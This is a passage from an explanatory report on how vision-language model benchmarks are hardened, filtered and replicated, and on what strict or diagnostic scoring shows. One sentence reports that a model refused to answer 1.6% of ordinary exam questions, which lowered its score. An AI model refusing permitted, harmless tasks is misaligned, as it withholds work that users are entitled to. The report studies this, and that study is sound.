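| Random choice | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The text filter, the step aimed at shortcuts, lowered the 22 models' scores by only 5.3 points on average. Adding answer options lowered them by another 12.0 points, and moving the question into the image lowered them by 8.5 more. The 5.3-point figure is approximate because the validation split contains different questions.

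The filter was also lenient, since it kept questions that two of the four models answered correctly every time. Newer language models can recall more facts than those 2024 models could, which may be why Asadi and colleagues later found that commercial models scored 45% to 50% on MMMU-Pro without images.

The third step lowered models' scores by between 3.9 and 21.8 points. Poor reading of the text explains little of this variation. LLaVA-OneVision-72B transcribed the questions about as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B (87.8% against 88.1%), yet it scored 24.0% on the picture-only version and InternVL2 scored 38.0%. VILA scored 14.1%, which is close to chance, but it got 35.9% of the same questions right when they were given as text, so it can't have lacked the subject knowledge. The picture-only version tests whether a model can work from a screenshot. This is useful because people do send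 screenshots, but it isn't a cleaner measure of what MMMU was designed to test.

### What ten options do to a guesser

If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest, going from four options to ten lowers its expected score by

(1 − p)/4 − (1 − p)/10 = 0.15(1 − p).

With no change in ability, a model that can answer none of the questions without guessing loses 15 points, one that can answer 40% loses 9, and one that can answer 90% loses 1.5.

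Not every MMMU-Pro question has ten options, so random choice fell by 12.1 points, from 24.9% to 12.8%. If s is the four-option score, the share of questions on which the model guesses is (1 − s)/0.751, and its expected loss is

0.121 × (1 − s)/0.751 ≈ 0.16(1 − s).

For GPT-4o, this predicts a loss of 5.7 points, and the actual loss was 10.7. Across the 22 models, the average predicted loss was 8.4 points and the average actual loss was 12.0. Fewer lucky guesses can therefore explain about 70% of the drop from adding options.

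Partial knowledge probably accounts for much of the rest. A model that can rule out half of the options and then guesses scores 50% with four options and 20% with ten, so it loses twice as many points as a model that guesses blindly. MMMU-Pro found that models often chose the closest-looking option instead of working out the answer, and extra near-misses expose this weakness. The new options improve the test, provided that none of them is also defensible.

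### MMMU-Pro scores since its release

The best official score at release was GPT-4o's 51.9%. Fourteen months later, in November 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed 81.0% for that model, 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 68.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (transcribed in Kellogg, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 81.2% without tools and 82.1% with them, compared with 79.5% and 80.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI treats this 1.7-point increase as evidence of better visual perception, but on 1,730 questions it is only about 1.3 standard errors.

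Vals AI's scores are higher because it uses the four-option form.

| Model | Developer's or designers' score | Vals AI, four options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 51.9% | 64.0% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 87.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.5% | 86.7% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 87.5% | 6.3 |

The two GPT-4o scores come from different versions of the model, but MMMU-Pro reports a four-option score of 64.7%, almost the same as Vals AI's. The harder format now lowers leading models' scores about half as much as it lowered GPT-4o's.

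An aggregator website lists a far higher score, 94% for GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI's table has no MMMU-Pro score for the Pro version, but it lists 94.4% for that version on GPQA Diamond, a text-only science test, so the aggregator may have copied the wrong row. To reach 94%, the Pro version would have had to make about two thirds fewer errors than GPT-5.4. It made 22% fewer on GPQA Diamond and 38% fewer on BrowseComp, a web search test. LLM Stats, another aggregator, ranked GPT-5.4 first, with 81.2%. The 94% shouldn't count as a result until someone can show who measured it.

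In late 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon joint first, both with 89%. The first and fifth models on Vals AI's leaderboard are 1.7 points apart, which gives a saturation index of about 0.94 by Akhtar and colleagues' formula.

The human scores for MMMU-Pro are estimates, because nobody took the new test. MMMU-Pro reuses the original MMMU experts' answers where they had written out their reasoning, and replaces the rest with random picks from the longer list of options. This gives 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the low-, middle- and high-scoring experts. The method also assumes that people do as well with a photographed question as with a typed one, which seems reasonable.

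Anthropic has stopped reporting MMMU-Pro results for a different reason. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a section on the benchmark, but the card for Claude Mythos Preview two months later omits the results. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the later card, Anthropic had found a large share of the benchmark's images in its training data, on pages from textbooks and homework sites. MMMU-Pro's three steps can't fix this because they keep the original images and correct answers. A model that has learned the solution from a textbook page can find it among ten options as easily as among four.

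### MMGist keeps 7,262 of 23,250 items

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, applied filters to 18 benchmarks at once, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista, AI2D and RealWorldQA. Part of their motive was cost, since a single run of one mid-sized model on all 18 took 775 GPU hours. They used three filters:

| Filter | Rule for removing an item | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Five models without the image average above 50% (80% for yes/no items) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
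| Saturation | Twelve VLMs with the image average above 90% | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faults | Three of five AI judges find a fault and a person confirms it | 1,569 | 7,262 |

In the first two filters, each model answered each item eight times, so a single lucky guess made little difference. The faults include wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and answers that the grading program can't match reliably.

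Text shortcuts and saturation largely affected the same items. In the full pool, models averaged above 90% accuracy with the image on 49.7% of the items, or about 11,600, but the saturation filter removed only 4,954. The text filter must already have removed the other 6,600, which made up about 70% of the items it removed.

The share of items kept after filtering varied widely between benchmarks. It was 96.0% for ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, and 15.7% for MMMU. The five models had averaged 51.2% on MMMU without images.

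The fault filter removed 18% of the items that reached it. Deleting the items that models get right raises the share of the remaining items that have wrong answer keys, as with Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean filter. A team that hardens a benchmark without rechecking the answers may therefore end up with a less accurate test than it started with.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on the full pool and on MMGist. The mean score was 20.3 points lower on MMGist, and the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader on both, fell from 77.3% to 65.2%. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that shortcuts and easy items had inflated the old scores. But part of the drop is automatic, because removing questions that almost every model gets right lowers the average even if those questions were good.

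The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and 21 of the 27 models moving by at most one place. So the items that MMGist removed had distorted the ranking little, and the old tests were good enough for choosing between two models of quite different ability. But a stable order is weak evidence that the old items measured vision. Strong VLMs tend to have strong language models, so questions that need no image can rank the models correctly without testing vision.

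A correlation of 0.98 is also easier to get than it sounds, because the models range from small ones with about two billion parameters to the best commercial systems, and nearly a third of the full pool consists of the MMGist items themselves. The order did change among closely matched models. GPT-5 and three others scored within 0.4 points of each other on the full pool, but on MMGist their scores spanned 4.3 points and GPT-5 fell from first of the four to last.

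Yuan and colleagues report that MMGist separates models 78% better than the pool of items it came from. They measure this as the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the mean, and most of the increase comes from the lower mean. The standard deviation rises by about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points, while the sampling error of a single score rises from about 0.3 to 0.6 points because there are fewer items. Relative to that error, the full pool still separates the models better. The fair comparison is with a random sample of the same size (7,262 items) from the pool. MMGist separates models nearly 20% better than that sample, and it costs less to run than the full pool.

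### Filtering with the models under test

The models that filtered MMGist's items are also ranked on it, which can bias the ranking in two directions. The saturation filter removes items that its panel gets right, which puts the panel at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses. The fault filter can favour the judges, because if they share a mistaken belief, they may vote to remove an item that would have counted against them, although in MMGist a person also had to agree to the removal.

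Both effects look small in this case. The panel for the saturation filter came from five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance). The seven ranked models from other developers rose, as expected from the first bias, but by only three places between them. None of the five judges rose in the ranking, and GPT-5 fell by three places.

MMMU-Pro raises a similar question about bias from the models used to build it, since GPT-4o wrote its new options and Claude 3.5 screened them. Of the 22 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the fewest points when the options were added, 8.7. But it was also one of the two strongest models, so a small loss was likely anyway. The result is only a reason to use models that aren't being tested to build the next benchmark.

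Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on the panel and suggest repeating it with newer models. That would keep the test difficult, but scores from different editions would not be comparable.

### New charts changed the ranking

The successors to ChartQA replaced the material instead of filtering it, and the order of the models did change. In *CharXiv*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) suspected that open models did well on older chart tests because they had trained on very similar questions. They took 174 questions from three such tests, including ChartQA, and made two altered sets, one with new questions about the same charts and one with new charts. Commercial models scored about the same. Most of the open models, all of which had trained on the official training questions of ChartQA and a related test, did much worse. SPHINX V2 fell the most, from 63.2% to 28.7% on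 the new questions.

CharXiv has 2,323 charts from scientific papers, which graduate students picked for variety. Each chart has four descriptive questions, for instance about its title or axis labels, and one that requires reasoning. On the reasoning questions, people scored 80.5%, GPT-4o 47.1% and the best open model 29.2%. On the 174 older questions, many open models had outscored the commercial ones.

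*ChartQAPro* shows a similar reversal. It collected 1,341 charts from 157 sources, compared with four sources for ChartQA, and added dashboards, hypothetical questions and questions that can't be answered from the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90.5% on ChartQA to 55.8% on ChartQAPro. Open models had nearly caught up with it on ChartQA, but the best of them scored 37.2% on ChartQAPro. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the test, since the annotators agreed on only 66% of the answers before discussing their disagreements.

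Filtering probably leaves rankings unchanged because the remaining items still resemble developers' training material. A model trained narrowly on such material keeps its advantage until it is tested on a different kind of chart. CharXiv may have the same problem to a lesser degree. *ChartMuseum* (2025), a later benchmark, sampled 50 CharXiv questions and found that they required much the same reasoning about different charts.

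Anthropic could check CharXiv for memorisation in a way it couldn't check MMMU-Pro. Most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs were in Anthropic's training text, so it changed the questions or images by hand to make new items of about equal difficulty. *Section 6* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new items. This suggests that memorisation added little to the original score, although the new items may have been slightly easier.

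### Mathematics problems with the text taken out

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, objected that the question text in mathematics benchmarks often describes the diagram. They took 40 problems each from MathVista, MMMU and a geometry test and deleted the sentences that repeated what the diagram showed. Most models then did worse with the diagram than they had with the full text and no diagram.

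MathVerse has 2,612 problems in geometry and functions, each in six versions. It sorts the text of a problem into descriptions of the figure ("triangle ABC"), properties that a careful viewer could see (two lines are parallel) and measurements (an angle of 45 degrees).

| Version | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, measurements, question | Diagram |
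| Text-lite | Properties, measurements, question | Diagram |
| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, measurements, question | Nothing |
| Vision-intensive | Measurements, question | Diagram |
| Vision-dominant | Properties, question | Diagram with measurements |
| Vision-only | Almost nothing | Diagram with everything written on it |

Because the underlying problem stays the same, a drop in accuracy from one version to the next shows which kind of information the model can't get from the diagram. If a model does well until the measurements move from the text into the diagram, it probably has trouble reading labels. A single accuracy score on MathVista can't show this. Two models from early 2024, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, scored more than five points higher without the diagram than with it.

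MathVerse is not fully independent of older tests, because 1,376 of its problems come from existing geometry benchmarks. Any of those problems that had already leaked into training data would still be contaminated in MathVerse.

### How long the repairs lasted

| Original | Successor | Drop at release | Successor's score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (2015) | VQA v2 (2017) | 6.1 points (MCB) | 87.0% (Molmo2-8B) |
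| MMMU (2023) | MMMU-Pro (2024) | 16.8 to 26.9 points | 81.2% (GPT-5.4); 90.6% with four options (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| ChartQA (2022) | CharXiv, reasoning (2024) | 38.6 points (GPT-4o) | 93.2% with tools (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ChartQA (2022) | ChartQAPro (2025) | 34.7 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | – |
| MathVista (2023) | MathVerse (2024) | – | – |
| 18 benchmarks | MMGist (2026) | 20.3 points (mean of 27 models) | 65.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

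The drops aren't strictly comparable, because some successors keep the old questions and others use new ones. MathVerse has no drop listed because it covers different mathematics from MathVista and reports several scores per model.

Scores on MMMU-Pro took at most 14 months to pass 69.1%, the score on the original MMMU that had led the designers to judge it too easy. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% in November 2025, 17 months after the benchmark's release and just above the human score. The summary *Claude Mythos Preview* reports a score of 93.2% from April 2026, but that score depends on tools. VQA v2 appears to have lasted longest, but its scores probably plateaued more because of how it marks answers than because of its paired photographs.

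Google DeepMind's November 2026 results table for Gemini 4 includes neither MMMU-Pro nor CharXiv. Its two tests of multimodal understanding are Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scores 72.5% and 58.6%, respectively.

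## What do diagnostic tests show that average accuracy hides?

On *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test of questions that are easy for people, the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five average 86% when they have to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

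The exam is a recent diagnostic benchmark, a test that shows which ability fails as well as how often a model is right. Several older ones became known for how badly models did on them, though newer models have since overcome some of those failures.

### Credit only for the whole group

VQA v2 matched each question with two photographs that had different answers but scored each answer separately, so a model that gave the same answer both times could still earn half the marks. Later tests give credit only when the model answers correctly for both images.

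*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 groups of two images and two captions. Both captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Recognising the mug and the grass doesn't help, because both are in both images. The model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four scores. It gets credit only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six, so chance is 16.7%. A model that ignores the images gives each caption the same score for both images, so it never gets credit.

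The best model in 2022 scored 14.5%, while crowd workers scored 85.5%. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 had reached 69.75% by 2025.

Some of the early failures had little to do with word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) sorted the 400 groups by what makes them difficult. In some groups the decisive object is tiny or blurred, and in others a caption fits both images when they are viewed separately, so even a perfect judge could fail. Only 171 groups test the intended skill without such complications. The three models they examined also did badly on those, so the weakness was real at the time, but a score on all 400 groups also reflects the other difficulties.

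MMVP, introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), contains 150 pairs of photographs. CLIP, the image encoder in many VLMs of the time, represents the two photographs in each pair almost identically (a cosine similarity above 0.95), although another encoder represents them differently. A typical question is whether a dog faces left or right. A model must answer correctly for both photographs to get credit for the pair, so random guessing scores 25%.

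Most of the models got fewer than 25% of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing. A model that can't tell the two photographs apart gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets half of the questions right and none of the pairs. Its average accuracy is the same as a guesser's, but the pair score distinguishes the two. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. Even GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind them on pairs.

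*NaturalBench* (2024) asks the same two questions about each photograph in a pair and gives a point only if all four answers are right. Each question has two options, so random guessing earns the point one time in sixteen. A model without the images gives the same answer for both photographs, and it always scores zero because the right answers differ. The newest open models of 2024 trailed people by 55 to 70 percentage points. Park and colleagues later used the same pairs to test a contamination detector.

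### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

Elementary perception tests resist shortcuts in another way, by using pictures for which background knowledge is almost no help. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) uses lines, circles and squares drawn by a program for seven tasks. The model counts how often two lines cross, says whether two circles overlap, identifies a circled letter in a word, and follows coloured paths on a small subway map. It also counts overlapping shapes, nested squares, and the rows and columns of a grid.

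Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.7% on AI2D and 90.8% on ChartQA, yet it correctly counted the crossings of two lines only 75.4% of the time and subway paths 58.2% of the time. It averaged 77.8% across the diagnostic tasks, the best of four commercial models, which together averaged 58.1%. Guessing would score 24%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not report a measured human average.

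Most models were much more accurate when the shapes were farther apart, and some came close to 100%. In two small open models, simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output were at least 99.47% accurate on two of the tasks. The encoder's output therefore contained the answer, but the language model failed to use it.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* had attributed the errors to the encoder, because VLMs built on CLIP did worst on the kinds of detail that CLIP itself missed. Both explanations can be right, since MMVP consists of photographs chosen because CLIP confuses them, while the classifiers were tested on plain shapes. The two faults need different repairs, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which fault caused the errors.

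| Test | Credit requires | Chance | People | Models at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (2022) | All four comparisons | 16.7% | 85.5% | 14.5% (best) | 69.8% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| MMVP (2024) | Both answers | 25% | 95.7% of single questions | Mostly below 25% | – |
| NaturalBench (2024) | All four answers | 6.3% with two options | – | 55 to 70 points below people (open models) | – |
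| "VLMs are blind" (2024) | Each answer separately | 24% | 100% (expected) | 77.8% (best) | 97.0% (a small Qwen3.5 model, 2026) |

The 97.0% score, which comes from Qwen's own table, shows that at least one recent model family can do these tasks. But a program draws the images, so a developer can generate unlimited training images, and the score may not carry over to other pictures with crossing lines.

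BLINK, another 2024 test, turns classic computer-vision tasks into questions for VLMs. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also did far worse than people on BLINK.

### Pictures that contradict the usual answer

*Vision Language Models are Biased* uses counterfactual images, which show something that is normally false, such as an animal with an extra leg. A model that answers from general knowledge will give the usual number of legs, which would be right for an ordinary photograph but is wrong here.

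*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, does something similar with 27 classic optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The researchers made altered versions in which the lines really are unequal, and plain versions without the arrowheads. A model had to answer both the question and its reverse correctly. The table shows how models released in 2025 did on the 11 illusions about size.

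| Model | Illusion, sizes equal | Illusion, sizes unequal | Plain, sizes equal | Plain, sizes unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 23.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 41.1% | 92.6% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.5% | 72.3% | 90.9% | 78.1% |

GPT-5 scored 98.4% on the original illusions because it answered "equal" almost regardless of what the picture showed. The other models were no better at telling equal sizes from unequal ones. In every row, the first two scores add up to about 100, which is what a model gets if its answer doesn't depend on the actual sizes. The models differed only in how often they answered "equal". On the plain shapes, the sums are between 150 and 170, so the models could detect many of the size differences once the illusion was gone.

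When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the image, its score on the altered illusions rose from 2.0% to 66.0%, but its score on the originals fell from 98.4% to 14.1%. The sum of the two scores fell from about 100 to 80. Sun and colleagues take the gain on the altered illusions as proof that the model could detect the difference all along. However, the instruction seems to have changed which answer the model tended to give, and there is no sign that it examined the images more carefully.

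In late 2026, models still sometimes answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, but this accounted for only 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### How *Humanity's First Exam* works

Google announced Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image. Each family starts from one question that is simple to explain, needs no expertise and makes a model look foolish if it fails. The other three are variants with the same logic. In one family, the model must name the colours of certain letters in a sign, which are the third letter of each word in one version and all the vowels in another.

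Clean questions were hard to write. Most human raters could solve the first question in 251 families, but an audit removed 115 of these families because of ambiguity, wrong answer keys, uneven variants or grading problems.

Each model answers every question six times without tools. If it is right c times out of six, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct runs. Five correct runs out of six give 5/15, or one third. Multiplying this value for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

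| Model | One try | Four tries, all right | Sixteen tries, all right | Sixteen tries, vision families only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
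| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

### Are the errors random or fixed?

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get 16 tries in a row right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models average 86% on this measure, which suggests that their errors are not random.

| Where a 3% error rate comes from | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries at a family |
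|---|---|---|
| Any try can fail at random | 89% | 61% |
| 3% of questions always fail, scattered over the families | 97% | 89% |
| 3% of questions always fail, all in the same families | 97% | 97% |
| Actual average of the top five | 95.5% | 85.8% |

The result for four tries at one question would be near 89% if errors were random slips, and near 97% if the model failed the same questions every time. Apart from sampling error, it can't be lower than 89%, because any difference in difficulty between questions raises it. The actual result is 95.5%, which shows that most of the leading models' errors recur on the same questions. The 85.8% result for families suggests that a model usually fails one version of a question rather than all four.

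GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model failing the same questions repeatedly. It gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong on all four tries and nearly all the others right every time. Asking again barely helps, since it has a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries, compared with 97.8% for a single try. If its errors were random, the majority answer from three tries would be right 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far less predictable and gives both right and wrong answers on about 31% of the questions.

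Different models also tend to fail the same version of a question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, failing 78 of 108 tries, while there were only 11 errors on the other three versions combined. This could reflect a real blind spot or a wrong answer key. The exam's designers checked this family by hand and found no fault, but human raters had solved only the first version in each family. A model that reviewed the wrong answers judged 3% of them possibly correct. That is about 170 answers, more than twice the 73 that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong in total. Faulty keys could therefore explain a larger share of the best model's errors than of the average model's.

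*Humanity's First Exam* concludes that models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because the top models solve nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is too easy to support the conclusion. Someone guessing with a 20% chance of being right would also succeed at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time. Solving three similar questions also does little for a user whose question the model misses on every try.

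### Most of the errors are in seeing

Two AI judges sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% and 72% of them to perception errors. Misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects account for 23%. Many are nearly right, such as a count that is off by one.

The 73% figure reflects weak models more than strong ones, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone produced a third of the wrong answers. Images also appear in 58% of the questions, so it is unsurprising that most errors are visual. The scores by subject are better evidence that vision is the weak point. Gemini 4 Carbon gets all 16 tries right on 97.5% of the mathematics and rule-following families, but on only 69.9% of the vision families.

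Longer reasoning does little to close this gap. When Gemini 4 Carbon switches from low to high reasoning effort, its 16-try score rises by 42 points on mathematics but only 3 on vision. Across the 18 models, object counting improves by an average of only 1.9 points. Rechecking a calculation can reveal a mistake, but thinking longer apparently does little to help a model that has misread an image.

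People show the opposite pattern from models, which an average over all subjects would hide. On the draft questions, raters were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics (76%), whereas models score 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. The raters and models answered different sets of questions, so only the ranking of subjects is comparable.

### Do designers choose questions that make models look weak?

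A draft question qualified for the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

The designers reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those models. This makes comparisons among the new models fairer, but not comparisons with older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was used to select the questions, scores 83.6% on a single try and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 95.6%, but part of that gain may come from choosing questions that the older model had failed.

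HumanSightBench shows how much the choice of questions affects scores. Su and colleagues collected short questions about images, kept only those that three people had all answered correctly, and then removed the ones that were too easy for models, which left 2,876. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%, even though it needed only one right answer in three tries at each question. The same model scores 96.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* with a single try. People find both tests easy, so the gap of more than 30 points is probably due largely to how the questions were chosen.

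The contrast is even greater for counting. No model scored above 27.5% on HumanSightBench's counting questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, had scored 96% to 97% on CountBench. Neither figure measures how accurately VLMs count in general. A hand-picked set of failures proves that the failures exist and can show what they have in common, but estimating how often they occur in practice would require a random sample of the pictures people send to these models.

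### Does strict scoring make every model look bad?

Requiring several right answers lowers any score below 100% unless all the errors fall in the same groups. If a model's average accuracy is a and each group has n answers, its group score lies between

1 − n(1 − a) and a,

or between zero and a if the first value is negative. With 80% accuracy and groups of four, the group score can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and it is 41% if the errors are independent. A fall from 80% to 41% is therefore no sign of a special weakness. It becomes informative only next to a human score under the same rule, or next to the score that independent errors would give.

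Unlike Winoground, *Humanity's First Exam* has no such human score. Its raters tried each question once and saw only the first question of each family. They were right 90.8% of the time, less often than 12 of the 18 models. If their errors were random, they would get all 16 tries right only 21% of the time. Some of their errors would surely recur on every try, so the real figure would be higher, but the 86% is not evidence that the leading models are less reliable than people.

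Strict scoring can also separate models better. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single tries, which is about 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Under strict scoring over 16 tries, the lead is 11.9 points, or 3.0 standard errors. But GPT-6.2 Sol's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon stays at about 1.5 standard errors, even though it grows from 1.7 to 6.4 points. Strict scoring also magnifies failures unrelated to perception. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

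Zhu, Zhang and Tang object more specifically that Winoground's rule can fail a model that picks the right caption for each image. For example, a model might give the first image 0.9 with its own caption and 0.8 with the other, and the second image 0.6 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. It fails because the second caption scores higher with the wrong image (0.8) than with the right one (0.6). They propose comparing the totals of the two possible matchings instead, here 1.5 for the correct one and 1.1 for the other. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score rises from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human score of 85.5%.

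Part of the rise comes from luck, because the chance level goes up from one in six to one in two. GPT-4.1 still makes a large gain after correcting for chance, from 64% to 83%. But the new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. The crowd workers couldn't use this fact because they saw only one image and one caption at a time. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score substantially higher if they could see both images and both captions together, so GPT-4.1 has not been shown to beat people at the same task. The stricter rule is also more realistic for someone who sends a model a single photograph, because the model then has no second image for comparison.

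## Do fresh and private tests confirm the gains, and how long do they last?

Fresh questions usually lower scores but leave the ranking of models roughly unchanged. On questions made from new scientific papers in 2024, 14 models scored 14 to 44 points lower than on AI2D, ChartQA and DocVQA, and two fell four places in the ranking. In November 2026, the best models scored 64% on a new test of scientific images and 57% on a private test of professional work with drawings and scans. The gaps don't measure how inflated the old scores were, because the new tests are also harder and require more than vision.

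### How a replication can expose memory

A replication follows a benchmark's original procedure with new material. If the new items are as difficult as the old ones, a model should lose the points it gained from memorisation. This loss is f(1 − a), where f is the share of old items it had memorised and a is its true accuracy.

A model that scores 90% without any memorised answers should score about 90% on a fresh test. A model that reached 90% by memorising half of the items got only 80% of the others right, so it should fall to about 80%. Leaks that affect some models more than others should therefore change the ranking.

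A leak that all models share would not change their ranking. If every model had memorised the same 40% of the items, old scores of 95% and 85% would become 92% and 75% on equally hard new items, in the same order. VLM developers use many of the same web pages and open datasets, so a shared leak could easily happen, and a stable ranking is only weak evidence against one. A model released before the old benchmark would be a useful control, since it can't have been trained on the items. If its score falls about as far as those of newer models with similar accuracy, the new items are probably harder.

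### ImageNetV2 lowered the scores and kept the order

The best-known replication in computer vision predates VLMs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image-recognition benchmark. Researchers had tuned their classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, so the scores might have depended on those particular images. For the new ImageNet test set, now called ImageNetV2, the team collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers sorted the photographs under nearly the original instructions, and the team picked 10,000.

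On new test images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which Recht and colleagues equate with losing about five years of progress. But the ranking of classifiers hardly changed, and the newer ones didn't fall further than the older ones, even though they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points, while the best model lost 10.7.

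Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the advantage a model had because its makers tuned it to the old test images. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point. The adaptivity and distribution gaps both lower the new score, and nobody can separate their effects using a single model's results.

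The distribution gap can be surprisingly large. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate photograph belonged to a given class. Researchers then used the same pool of photographs to make three test sets that differed in how many workers had to agree that a photograph belonged to its class.

| How the team chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
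|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three sets by hand. A detail of the selection process changed the average result by 14 points, from a large apparent failure to a slight improvement.

Even the matched set may have been harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that the share of workers who would choose an image can only be estimated, and that matching noisy estimates introduces a bias. Suppose two thirds of the candidate photographs are mediocre and would be chosen by half of all workers, while the rest are good and would be chosen by 80%. Among the photographs that exactly seven out of ten workers picked, the true share averages only 64%, because some mediocre ones were picked unusually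 often by chance. The original images had already passed an earlier selection, so fewer of them would have estimates inflated in this way.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the order survived. If a model has skill s and the images' difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. A test that is harder only on average shifts every model by the same distance along the curve. This fits CIFAR-10 very well. A shift of 0.45 reproduces the new scores of all seven classifiers in the team's summary table to within half a point, from 73.1% for the weakest to 95.5% for the strongest.

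Greater difficulty is therefore the more likely explanation for the fall, although the team acknowledges that a tuning advantage shared by all models could look similar. People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, so the new images seem to be harder only for the models.

### Questions from papers newer than the models

A test for VLMs can avoid leaked items by using material published after the models finished training. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *LiveXiv*, built such a test from scientific preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before journal review. Programs and AI models do all the work:

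1. A program extracts the figures and tables from recent papers, with their captions and data.
2. GPT-4o writes questions and answers about them.
3. A text-only model tries each question several times, and the program discards those it consistently gets right. This removes about 30%.
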